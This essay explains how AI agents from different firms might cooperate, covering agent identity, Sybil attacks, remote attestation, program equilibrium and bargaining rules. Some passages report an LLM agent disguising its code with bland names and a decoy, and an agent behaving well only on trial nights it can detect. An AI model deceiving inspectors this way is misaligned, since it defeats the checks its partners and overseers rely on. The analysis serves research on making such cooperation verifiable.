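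NIST's work on agent identity is advisory and at an early stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. SpruceID, which sells identity software, argued in its response for a lasting identity with short-lived permissions for each task. This would let Brook recognise Alder's agent every night without giving the agent a permanent right to use the machines.

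In an August post, NIST promised a follow-up on principles for durable agent identity, which it published on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Both are blog posts, so neither is binding. The August post called for short-lived tokens that have narrow permissions and that only the intended recipient accepts. Companies can follow that advice now, but the NCCoE still describes its own agent identity work as a "potential" project.

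Governments face the same gap as companies. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, according to intelligence official Doug Cossa, the US government has no unified system across its agencies for establishing AI agents' identities.

### Why a free new name defeats a bad record

A valid token shows that Alder authorised tonight's request, but Brook may also want to know how Alder's agents behaved on earlier nights. Reputation can discourage cheating only if others can recognise an agent that has cheated before.

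Suppose many companies trade computing time on an open exchange, where each agent plays the padding game with a different partner every night. Partners restrain themselves towards an agent with a clean record or no record at all, and pad against one that has padded before. An agent could then earn the following over ten nights:

| Strategy | Total payoff |
|---|---|
| Restrain itself every night under one name | 10 × 2 = 20 |
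| Pad every night under one name | 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 |
| Pad every night under a new, free name | 10 × 3 = 30 |

The bad record makes padding unprofitable for an agent that keeps its name, but has no effect on an agent that drops the name before the next night. If taking a new name deducted *c* points, an agent that changed its name every night would earn 3 − *c* a night. Over a long run, it would earn more through restraint if *c* were above 1.

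The exchange could instead distrust newcomers. Suppose partners pad against every new name on its first night, and trust it from the second night if it restrained itself. A cheat must now accept 0 on the first night to earn 3 on the second. If it changes its name after each cheat, it averages 1.5 a night, less than the 2 it could earn by keeping the same name and continuing to restrain itself. But every honest newcomer also earns 0 on its first night instead of 2.

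A Sybil attack, in which one actor creates many false identities to undermine a system, can defeat this rule too. If an actor runs 50 copies of an agent and can pair them with one another, the copies can give each other clean records without facing a suspicious stranger. Extra names can also bring in extra resources. Suppose the exchange divides 90 spare machines equally among three companies, giving each 30. If one company registers seven agents under different names, the exchange sees nine applicants and gives each 10 machines, so that company gets 70. People have long created false accounts, but AI agents make it easier to keep many of them active and negotiating at once.

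Chan and colleagues propose making agents answerable through identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to licence plates, which connect cars to drivers. With identity binding, the exchange could keep one record for each company and give the company with seven agents a single share of 30 machines. Someone could still set up several companies, but would have to pay for each and pass the identity check again.

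Banks already verify their customers, and online services often require a login. But Chan and colleagues note that a login may reveal only a pseudonym, and that in 2025 agents dealing directly with one another had no comparable system. They also want a way to identify other responsible parties, such as an insurer that has agreed to cover an agent's mistakes.

Affonso found differences between model generations, so even a record tied to the right company can mislead if the company has since switched models.

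### What certification and attestation can prove

Chan and colleagues' second proposal is certification, a system for making, checking and revoking claims about an agent instance. A certificate might cover the data the agent collects, the tools it can use, or how much it may do without human approval. An agent ID would identify the instance and link to its certificates. Other agents could then refuse to deal with an agent that lacked certain safeguards, much as browsers warn people about websites without a secure connection.

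Remote attestation can supply evidence for some of these claims. Suppose Alder's certificate covers an approved version of its agent software. Brook could check that Alder is running that version as follows:

1. Brook sends Alder's machine a new random number.
2. Security hardware in the machine takes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it together with the number. The signing key never leaves the hardware.
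3. Brook checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. The random number prevents Alder from reusing an old answer.

Attestation proves that certain software is running on certain hardware, provided the hardware is sound. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes how a company can attest its own agents before issuing them short-lived credentials. NIST notes that many people expect cloud services to make better use of hardware that supports attestation, but that agents will also keep running on people's own computers.

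The fingerprint covers only what the hardware measures. If Alder's software sends its prompts to a model on a developer's servers, attesting Alder's machine doesn't show which model answers. Even a fingerprint of the model's weights can't show how the model will behave. The same weights may produce restraint under one set of instructions and padding under another, and the agent's memory and incoming messages keep changing after the check. Attestation can show that Alder runs the same model an independent evaluator tested, but the evaluator's results may still be a poor guide to what Alder does on the cluster.

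### The privacy objection

Flanagan worries that identifying agents could reveal private information about the people they act for. She imagines someone asking an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Ordinary web tracking might show that this person had visited several airline sites, but a record of the agent's instructions could reveal the medical condition, the budget and the interview. If several services could link the agent's actions to the same person, they could piece together even more.

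Chan and colleagues reply that linking an identity to an agent does not require making the identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the person's name and release it only to authorised parties, for example in a legal case. The agent could also prove that a real person is responsible for it without revealing who. This protects the traveller from the airline, but the intermediary becomes an attractive target for thieves and governments because it can connect many agents to their users.

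Alternatively, the intermediary could give each person a different lasting pseudonym at each service. An airline could then recognise a returning customer, and an exchange could limit each person to one share, but neither could match its records to the other's. However, someone banned from one exchange for cheating would join the next with a clean record unless the intermediary passed on the ban.

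## Commitments made credible by inspecting the other system

A valid credential can show that a message comes from Alder's agent, but it gives Brook no reason to believe what the agent promises. Suppose the agent promises to request only the hours that tonight's forecast needs. In the padding game, it does better by padding its request no matter what Brook's agent does, so Brook should expect it to break the promise. A promise or threat is a credible commitment if others have good reason to expect its maker to carry it out. Because the agent is software, Alder could make such a commitment in an unusual way, by letting Brook read the program that decides what to request.

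### Programs as moves

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and returns a move, and the players get the payoffs from the usual table. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. Moshe Tennenholtz defined the idea in 2004, but the standard example is older. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces it to papers from 1984 and 1988. Game theorists often call the program in this example CliqueBot:

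```python
def CliqueBot(other_program):
    if other_program == my_own_source_code:
        return "restrain"
    return "pad"
```

If both companies submit CliqueBot, each program finds that the other is identical to itself, so both restrain themselves and each company gets 2. If Brook switches to a program that differs by even one character, Alder's program will pad. Brook then gets 1 if its new program pads and 0 if it restrains itself. Both are worse than 2, so Brook has no reason to switch, and neither does Alder.

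Padding is still the better move in the table if the other agent's move is fixed. But Brook can't assume Alder's move will stay the same if Brook changes its program, because Alder's program reads Brook's before it moves. The two companies can therefore reach (2,2) in a single night, even with no penalties, no reputations at stake and no prospect of meeting again.

CliqueBot is brittle, however. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect. A Python version will also defect against a C++ version, even if the two always behave identically. This matters most for systems from different developers, which have no reason to contain the same text. Alder and Brook could agree to use the same file, but if Alder's developer fixed a spelling mistake on Tuesday and Brook's didn't update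 until Friday, both agents would pad for three nights.

### Cooperation by proof

Alder cares what Brook's program will do, and its exact text matters only as evidence of that. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", looks for a proof about the other program's behaviour:

```python
def DupocBot(other_program):
    # Search all proofs of up to k characters
    if proof_exists("other_program restrains itself against me", k):
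        return "restrain"
    return "pad"
```

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) presents an unlimited version of this idea, called FairBot. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) notes that the two programs can be written in different programming languages.

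No program can exploit DupocBot, because it restrains itself only after finding a proof that the other program will too, and a sound proof system proves only true statements. DupocBot therefore never gets 0. It pads against a program that always pads, because it finds no proof. When the other program always restrains itself, DupocBot finds a short proof and restrains itself too if the limit *k* leaves enough room for the proof, which a limit of ten characters would not.

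If both companies submit DupocBot and *k* is large enough, both copies restrain themselves. Each copy does so only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to imply that both searches will run out and both agents will pad. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them initially gave the right answer with a valid argument.

The reason is a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be the sentence "DupocBot restrains itself against its copy". If P has a proof of at most *k* characters, the search will find it and DupocBot will restrain itself, which makes P true. Brook can work this out from the code without knowing whether such a proof exists, and the proof system can likewise prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself.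 So there is a proof of P, both searches find it, and both agents restrain themselves.

The theorem has a short proof, which uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if L is provable, then P is true". Logicians have a standard method for building such sentences.

1. Assume for now that L is provable.
2. The system can then prove what L means: if L is provable, P is true.
3. The system can also prove that L is provable, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that it can write out line by line.
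4. Since the system can prove that L is provable, and that P follows from this, it can prove P.
5. DupocBot's code guarantees that if P is provable, P is true. So P is true.
6. The argument started by assuming that L is provable and arrived at P. It has therefore established "if L is provable, then P is true", which is L itself.
7. The system can carry out this whole argument, so it has a proof of L. That L is provable is now a fact rather than an assumption, and P follows from it.

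DupocBot can use only proofs of up to *k* characters, so the proof of P must fit within that limit. P mentions *k*, but writing *k* takes only as many characters as it has digits, which is seven for a million. Critch added up the lengths of the steps and found that the proof's length grows much more slowly than *k*, so the proof fits once *k* is large enough.

DupocBot is impractical as written because it searches for a proof by checking every possible string of characters in alphabetical order. Real proof software searches more efficiently, and Critch and colleagues expect their results to apply to such software too.

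### When the programs have different designs

Unlike CliqueBot, DupocBot can cooperate with a program that isn't an exact copy of itself. Critch proves that two different programs will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and if each allows longer proofs when the other program is longer. The limits on proof length can differ between the programs, provided both are large enough. The theorem assumes that both programs use the same proof system, so Alder's and Brook's developers would still need a common standard.

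A program could also run the other program and copy its move. Two such programs would run each other forever, but Oesterheld's "grounded" version prevents this. With a small probability, say 10 per cent, it restrains itself without running the other program, and otherwise it copies the other program's move. When two grounded programs meet, the chain of simulations stops after about ten runs on average. The last run always restrains itself, and every program in the chain copies that move. A program that always pads would get 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 against a grounded program, less than the 2 it would get by restraining itself. On the padding table, any probability above zero and up to one half works.

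Oesterheld compared four robust designs, including DupocBot and this one, and proved that they cooperate with one another in every combination. CliqueBot defects against all four. With these designs, Alder's developer could use proofs while Brook's used simulation, and the agents would still reach (2,2). This compatibility is much more useful for heterogeneous systems than an equilibrium between identical files.

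Cooperation is less certain for PrudentBot, one of the four designs. PrudentBot also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector, which lets it take advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone. Oesterheld's proofs ignore limits on proof length. With such limits, it is unknown whether PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot, or even with its own copy (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*). PrudentBot has to prove that the other program's search for a proof would fail, and nobody knows whether that proof can fit within the same limit as the search.

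Other programs that look cooperative do worse. CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", pads only if it finds a proof that the other program will pad. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when it meets DupocBot, and Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem with a symmetry argument. Swapping "restrain" and "pad" everywhere in DupocBot turns it into CupodBot. The same swap turns any proof about these programs into another valid proof of equal length, because the proof system treats the two words alike. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves when they meet. DupocBot never restrains itself against a program that pads, so DupocBot pads and CupodBot restrains itself.

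On the cluster, DupocBot would get 3 and CupodBot 0. Because two copies of DupocBot both restrain themselves, the swap also shows that two copies of CupodBot both pad when *k* is large. If Brook picked CupodBot because its rule sounded friendlier, Brook would get 0 against DupocBot, and both sides would pad if the partner also ran CupodBot.

Because intuition is unreliable here, Duclaux and colleagues put the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The results therefore don't depend on trusting the AI agents that wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Twelve programs can meet in 78 pairings, including each program against a copy of itself. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of these and showed that the other nine depend on the same kind of question about proof length as PrudentBot does.

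### Seeing only part of the other program

Alder may be unwilling to show Brook all of its code. Duclaux and colleagues model this as partial transparency, in which each program receives a belief about the other program instead of its source code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the other player might have submitted. A fixed rule, the transparency map, determines what belief each submitted program produces. Under full transparency, the belief assigns all its probability to the program the other player actually submitted. With no transparency, the belief is the same whatever the other player submits, so the players are playing the ordinary game. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes an earlier approach, in which programs cooperate according to how similar they are.

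Duclaux and colleagues tested partial transparency on eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. The payoffs match those in the padding table, except that each player gets one point less when the other defects. Transparency is measured from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removes. Each program has a level of caution. With a caution of 0.8, Brook's program restrains itself only if it assigns at least 80 per cent probability to the other program being one that it would restrain itself against if it could identify it.

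The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium. Behavioural signals tend to mix up programs that act alike, while code signals tend to mix up programs with similar text.

| Caution | Behavioural signal | Code signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

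The change is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and behavioural signals, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection, and at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population above the threshold ended in full cooperation, while almost all below it ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

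More transparency therefore supported more cooperation in this model, which would also help colluding agents. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs chosen and on how the unsettled pairings come out. If those pairings are assumed to come out the opposite way, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but at lower levels cooperative equilibria can appear and then disappear as transparency rises. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Alder and Brook are two companies making one choice, so they can't rely on successful programs spreading through a population.

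Duclaux and colleagues also prove that transparency is useless when each player can change what its program does without changing what the other observes. The outcomes are then the same as in the ordinary game. Suppose Brook may run Alder's program on twenty trial nights but not read it. Alder could submit a program that pads on every night except those twenty. Trials deter this only if the program can't distinguish a trial from a real night.

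### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people had to write and analyse these programs by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can do both.

They first tested how well models read code, using their benchmark SPARC, which contains 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Given a program's code, a model predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6 per cent correct on the original code and 84.2 per cent after the experimenters removed the comments and scrambled the names of functions and variables. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped the weaker models a great deal, raising Mistral Small from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. The models made more mistakes on programs that used random choices.

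These models are now old, and current ones would probably score higher. But SPARC's questions concern a single, very simple partner, whereas Alder needs to know how Brook's program will respond to Alder's own. An accuracy of 88 per cent also falls far short of proof. If Alder's agent restrained itself whenever a language model predicted that Brook's would, Brook could look for a program that pads but that the model predicts will show restraint.

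Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. Each of the ten runs had ten stages. In each stage, each agent wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received the other's current code as input, and each agent saw its opponent's program from the previous stage before writing a new one. In a second set of runs, the programs played the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

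The instructions created three types of agent. One maximised its score, another did so as cooperatively as possible, and a third had permission to deceive. All three tended to earn most against the cooperative type, but the deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents. In a simulation where higher-scoring types became more common, the plain score-maximisers came to dominate in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could come to dominate, depending on the starting mix of types.

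Relying on readable code carries a risk, because an agent can disguise what its program does. In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply, and to hide this behind harmless-looking function names and a decoy function with a simpler rule. The final program left out the decoy but still predicted the opponent's move, using functions with bland names such as `pick_target` and `get_wrap_move`. Such names might mislead a hurried reader, though they would not affect a proof about the program's behaviour.

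The results are weak evidence for program equilibrium. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler, and many became versions of tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move and doesn't need to read code. Cooperation in these runs could therefore have come from the repeated rounds. A better test would use a single round and compare programs that can read each other's code with programs that can't.

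A smaller experiment addressed CliqueBot's brittleness. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked two agents running on DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without letting the agents coordinate. Over ten runs of twenty rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they did so again 305 times out of 306. This is encouraging because the two programs did not have to be identical. But the same model wrote both from the same instructions, which suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback. Alder's and Brook's agents come from different developers, and their ideas of what counts as a similar program could differ as much as the readings of the lamp did in Hayler and colleagues' experiment.

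### Can a neural network make this kind of commitment?

Alder's agent is a neural network with perhaps billions of numerical weights, whereas DupocBot is a few lines long. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, give two reasons why networks can't simply take each other's weights as input. A network that did so would have to be enormous, and if two networks read each other, each would have to grow whenever the other did. The weights are also a poor description of behaviour. Rearranging a network's internal units can change the order of its weights without changing its behaviour, so a comparison like CliqueBot's would fail constantly.

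Their reply is to have the language model write a short program that makes the moves, so that Brook needs to understand only the program. They had agents using o4-mini take turns improving their programs in response to each other's code. The agents quickly found the best joint outcome in three small coordination games, but their results were unstable in a harder task of gathering food together. In all of these tasks the agents gained by helping each other, so the experiments don't show whether a program can hold an agent to a promise that it would profit from breaking. The finished programs also didn't read each other's code. Instead, the language model read the opponent's program beforehand and wrote a program in response.

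In the padding game, the reply works only if the small program controls the request. Suppose Alder publishes DupocBot, but its language model can still send requests directly to the scheduler. Then the program Brook has read doesn't bind Alder. This is the case of undetectable changes, so both agents go back to padding. The companies could prevent this by having the scheduler run both programs and refuse requests from any other source. Remote attestation could show Brook that the scheduler was doing so. Alder must also be unable to replace its program after Brook has read it.

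Even then, the program needs a figure for how many hours the forecast requires. If that figure comes from Alder's language model, the model can inflate it, and the program will request more hours than the forecast needs. Brook could then lose machine-hours even after proving everything about the program. To prevent this, the program would need a figure that Alder can't manipulate, such as the hours that similar forecasts used on earlier nights. That would work well for routine jobs but badly for unusual ones, because no earlier record would support the request for an unusually large forecast.

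The small program is therefore most convincing for decisions with a few clear options and inputs that both sides can check, such as releasing a payment once the usage log shows 50 free machines. A program that calls a language model to decide whether a request is "reasonable" is a poor candidate, because Brook would again have to predict the model. Duclaux and colleagues hope that tools for examining a network's internal workings will eventually let agents make their decisions depend on parts of those workings, but their results so far concern toy programs.

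### Many equilibria, and credible threats

Even if these practical problems were solved, Alder and Brook would still have to choose which programs to submit. Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each proved a folk theorem for program games. As Lin and colleagues put it, programs can sustain any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of moves, possibly random ones, produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In the padding game, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by padding.

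The proof extends the idea behind CliqueBot. Each program plays its part of an agreement if the other program is the expected one, and punishes any other program. Suppose the companies agree that Brook's agent will always restrain itself, while Alder's will do so 60 per cent of the time and pad otherwise. Alder then averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 and Brook averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2. If either company submits a different program, the other company's program pads, and the company that changed gets at most 1. Neither gains by changing, so this lopsided agreement is an equilibrium. Mutual padding, the equal split at (2,2) and the mirror image of this agreement are also equilibria.

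Readable programs can therefore make an agreement credible without determining which agreement it should be. An unfair agreement can be as stable as a fair one, since Brook would rather accept 1.2 than be left with 1.

Threats become more credible too. In the scheduling game, where Alder prefers X and Brook prefers Y, Alder's agent could announce that it will choose X whatever happens. Brook's agent might not believe it, because if Brook's agent held to Y, Alder's agent would get 2 by giving in and 0 from a collision. But if Alder publishes a program that always chooses X and can no longer change it, Brook's best reply is X, so Alder gets 3 and Brook gets 2. If Brook has at the same time published a program that always chooses Y, the jobs collide every night and both companies get 0.

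## Choosing one agreement when several would be acceptable

The agents can settle the scheduling game by watching the same fair coin and following X on heads and Y on tails. The jobs then never collide, and each company averages 2.5 a night, compared with 1.2 when each agent randomises alone. The game is symmetric, meaning that for any possible pair of payoffs, the same pair with the players swapped is also possible. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) points out that in such games every impartial rule, meaning one that treats the players alike, selects the coin toss. Most divisions are asymmetric, though, and impartial rules can then select different agreements.

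### Two rules for the same twenty hours

Suppose the company that leases out the cluster offers Alder and Brook 20 extra hours to make up for an outage. The hours lapse unless the two companies' agents agree by midnight on how to divide them. An hour is worth one point to whichever company uses it, so the payoffs without an agreement are (0,0). Alder could use all 20 hours, but Brook has only enough compounds left to fill 10.

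A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one agreement from all those the parties could reach. The Nash solution, from 1950, picks the agreement with the largest product of the two parties' gains. If Brook gets *b* of the 20 hours and Alder gets the rest, the product is *b*(20 − *b*), which is largest at *b* = 10, so the Nash solution gives each of them 10 hours.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain and makes that fraction as large as it can be. Alder's best gain is 20 and Brook's is 10, so Alder must get twice as much as Brook. Alder gets about 13.3 and Brook about 6.7, which is two thirds of the best gain for each.

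The two rules share three assumptions and differ on a fourth. Both rule out any agreement that could be improved for one party without making the other worse off, treat the parties alike, and select the same agreement whatever units each party uses to measure its gains.

Nash assumed that removing agreements nobody was going to choose shouldn't change the outcome. Suppose Brook can at first use all 20 hours, so both rules give (10,10). Brook then loses a customer and can use only 10 hours, which rules out every agreement that gave it more than 10. Nash's rule still chooses (10,10), because that agreement is still available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule now gives Brook only 6.7, because Brook's best possible gain has halved.

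Kalai and Smorodinsky assumed instead that better options shouldn't hurt the party that has them. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose that in a different deal, the best agreements run in a straight line from (0,20) to (15,15), and from there to (20,0). Both rules give (15,15). Now suppose new equipment lets Brook have 14 even when Alder has 20, so the line runs straight from (0,20) to (20,14). Whatever Alder gets above zero, Brook could now get more than before. Yet Brook gets one point less under Nash's rule, which now picks (20,14), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each company about 15.4. No rule can satisfy both this assumption and the one it replaced, together with the three assumptions the two rules share.

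Stastny and colleagues list two other common rules. The table shows all four rules applied to the 20 hours, first as described and then with each hour worth two points to Brook.

| Rule | Picks the agreement with | Hours for Alder and Brook | If Brook's hours count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product of gains | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of each party's best gain | 13.3 and 6.7 | 13.3 and 6.7 |
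| Egalitarian | The largest gain for the party that gains less | 10 and 10 | 13.3 and 6.7 |
| Utilitarian | The largest total gain | Any division that uses all 20 | 10 and 10 |

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules require comparing Alder's points with Brook's, so an agent could gain by misstating what an hour is worth to its principal.

Now suppose Alder's agent insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky and demands 13.3 hours, while Brook's insists on Nash and demands 10. In the demand game that Nash proposed in 1953, as Rong and Roy describe it, each player receives its demand only if the two demands are jointly feasible. These demands total 23.3 hours, more than the hours available, so both companies get nothing, although either rule would have given Alder at least 10 hours and Brook at least 6.7. If each agent had instead insisted on the rule that favoured the other company, the demands would have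 totalled 16.7 hours. Both agents would have received what they demanded, and 3.3 hours would have gone unused.

Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where separately trained agents pursue different but defensible ideas of a good joint outcome.

### Torges's argument

It may seem that a sufficiently intelligent agent would never throw away 6.7 hours on a point of principle. Torges argues that intelligence may not prevent it:

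1. Systems that developers train separately may end up with different rules for what counts as an acceptable agreement, or with different prior beliefs about one another.
2. Many such rules and beliefs are reasonable, and individual rationality doesn't single out one of them. Greater intelligence therefore need not bring two systems together.
3. Any choice of a common rule favours one side, so choosing the rule is a bargaining problem too and can fail in the same way.
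4. It is therefore unsafe to leave the problem to the systems, however capable they become.

Torges supports the first premise with an analogy to human upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Western students offered 42 to 48 per cent on average, while average offers across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Language models learn from overlapping bodies of human text, so they may differ from one another less than those societies do. But Affonso measured a very wide gap between models' rates of cooperation.

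The second premise needs a reason why a clever agent would refuse 6.7 hours when the alternative is none. Torges answers that an agent known to accept anything invites bad offers. A developer might build in a commitment to refuse unfair offers, or the agent might pick one up in training or by imitating people. Although the agent can see that refusing leaves it worse off tonight, it has reason to keep a commitment that protects it from bad offers on other nights.

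#### Different beliefs

Two agents with the same idea of fairness can still end up with a bad outcome because of what they believe about each other. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) calls this the prior selection problem and illustrates it with an example of a threat.

Suppose Brook's agent threatens to freeze the cluster for the night unless Alder gives up some hours. Alder loses 3 points if it gives in and 10 if the cluster freezes. A freeze would also hurt Brook, so the threat may be a bluff. Alder's agent should give in if it thinks the chance that Brook's agent has bound itself to carry out the threat is above 30 per cent. If both agents start with an estimate of 50 per cent, Alder gives in and nothing freezes. If both start with 10 per cent, Brook's agent expects a refusal and doesn't make the threat. The cluster freezes when Brook's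 agent thinks Alder's agent starts with 50 per cent but it actually starts with 10.

The standard solution for games with private information assumes that the players begin with the same probabilities and know that they do. Clifton sees no reason to expect this of agents from different developers. If their probabilities differ, experience may not bring them into agreement. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* discusses cases in which several models of another agent fit the same evidence. For example, Alder would see a year without a freeze if Brook's agent always bluffed, but also if its threats were real and always worked.

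The agents could report their estimates and average them, but Alder's agent would then understate its estimate to make threats look useless. Clifton suggests that developers agree in advance on a formula for deriving the estimate from records both sides can see. One commenter on his post replied that the problem arises only when agents don't know whom they are facing. Readable programs would help with that, because Alder could check whether Brook's agent had bound itself, but neither agent could learn from them which division of the 20 hours is fair.

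#### The regress

Torges's third premise holds exactly in the example, because if the agents argue about rules instead of hours, 3.3 hours still depend on which rule they choose. Moving the argument to procedure doesn't help either. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) analyses a procedure in which each party states a claim and then competes for the right to propose a compromise. The outcome is the Nash solution if nobody can revise a claim and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if parties can revise freely. Alder's agent would therefore argue for free revision and Brook's against it.

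In other proposals, each party names a bargaining solution and a mechanism combines the two choices. Eric van Damme's 1986 mechanism favours the Nash solution, but Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that it can produce an agreement that could still be improved. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* describes a variant of another mechanism under which only the egalitarian solution is always an equilibrium. Since different mechanisms favour different solutions, the parties would have to agree on a mechanism first.

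The regress means that success isn't guaranteed, but choosing a rule can be easier than choosing a single agreement. Suppose the agents choose a rule for the next hundred windfalls, and Alder is as likely as Brook to be the company that can use only 10 hours. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky then both give each company an average of 10 hours per windfall, so both agents gain from agreeing on either rule and neither gains by holding out for one. The regress is most serious when each side already knows which rule favours it.

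### Can reasonable agents talk their way to a rule?

Torges considers the reply that advanced systems might work out the right axioms together, or at least axioms that both can accept. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives this some support. It argues that people who state reasons for their positions can debate, refine and sometimes reconcile them, whereas a bare ranking of outcomes leaves nothing to discuss.

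Alder's agent could argue that Brook gives up much less when the 20 hours are split (10,10), since Brook gets all the hours it could have used and Alder gets half. Brook's agent could reply that hours Brook was never going to receive are irrelevant. Both arguments are good, and economists have known them since 1975 and still use both solutions. Deliberation would at least rule out a division like (19,1), which none of the first three rules in the table supports, but it would leave Alder's share unsettled between 10 and 13.3 hours.

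They might then split the difference, giving Alder 11.7 hours and Brook 8.3. But if Alder's agent foresees this, it can claim to favor a rule that gives Alder 18 hours, which moves the midpoint to 14. The agents need a way to tell sincere principles from bargaining positions. Deliberation is thus a reasonable solution for agents that care much more about reaching agreement than about the last three hours. Torges worries that nothing guarantees training will produce such agents.

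### Commitment races

An agent can also try to avoid the discussion by binding itself beforehand. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger this creates among agents that choose purely by expected consequences and disregard how a situation came about. Suppose Alder's agent irrevocably commits to 19 hours, and Brook's agent learns of this while it is still free to choose. Brook's agent can have one hour or none, so it takes one. If Brook's agent had committed to 10 hours first, Alder's would have had to settle for the other 10.

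Each agent therefore gains by committing before it knows much about the other. Committing first here means committing before learning of the other's commitment, even if the other made it earlier. If both do this, their demands total 29 hours and both get nothing. In Kokotajlo's own example, two systems each resolve to punish bullying, but one counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and end up at war.

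Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent system might make such a foolish commitment, because the pressure is to commit early, before it has thought the matter through. He answers the objection that people rarely behave this way by noting that people can't rewrite themselves, while a program can make a devastating commitment by changing its code and can more easily convince others that the commitment is real. He says he isn't certain that the problem is a big one, and that reputation usually deters bullying when the stakes are low.

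One defence is to refuse unfair demands only some of the time. If Brook's agent thinks 10 hours is fair and Alder's demands 13.3, Brook's could accept with 74 per cent probability. Alder's agent would then expect 0.74 × 13.3, or just under 9.9 hours, and would do better by asking for 10. This removes the incentive to demand too much while still allowing a deal when the agents disagree about what is fair. If Alder's agent committed to its demand long ago and no longer responds to incentives, this doesn't help, and about a quarter of the deals fail.

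Commitments can also be conditional. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a 2026 post, divides bargaining into a phase in which agents choose their commitments and a later one in which they exchange demands. In the first phase, an agent might commit only to being impartial and choose a rule after it has learned more. It might also refuse to look at the other agent's commitments, to show that an early demand can't influence it, but the other agent can do the same. The model doesn't assume that the agents end up in an equilibrium, which seems right for systems that have never met.

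### Experiments with learning agents and language models

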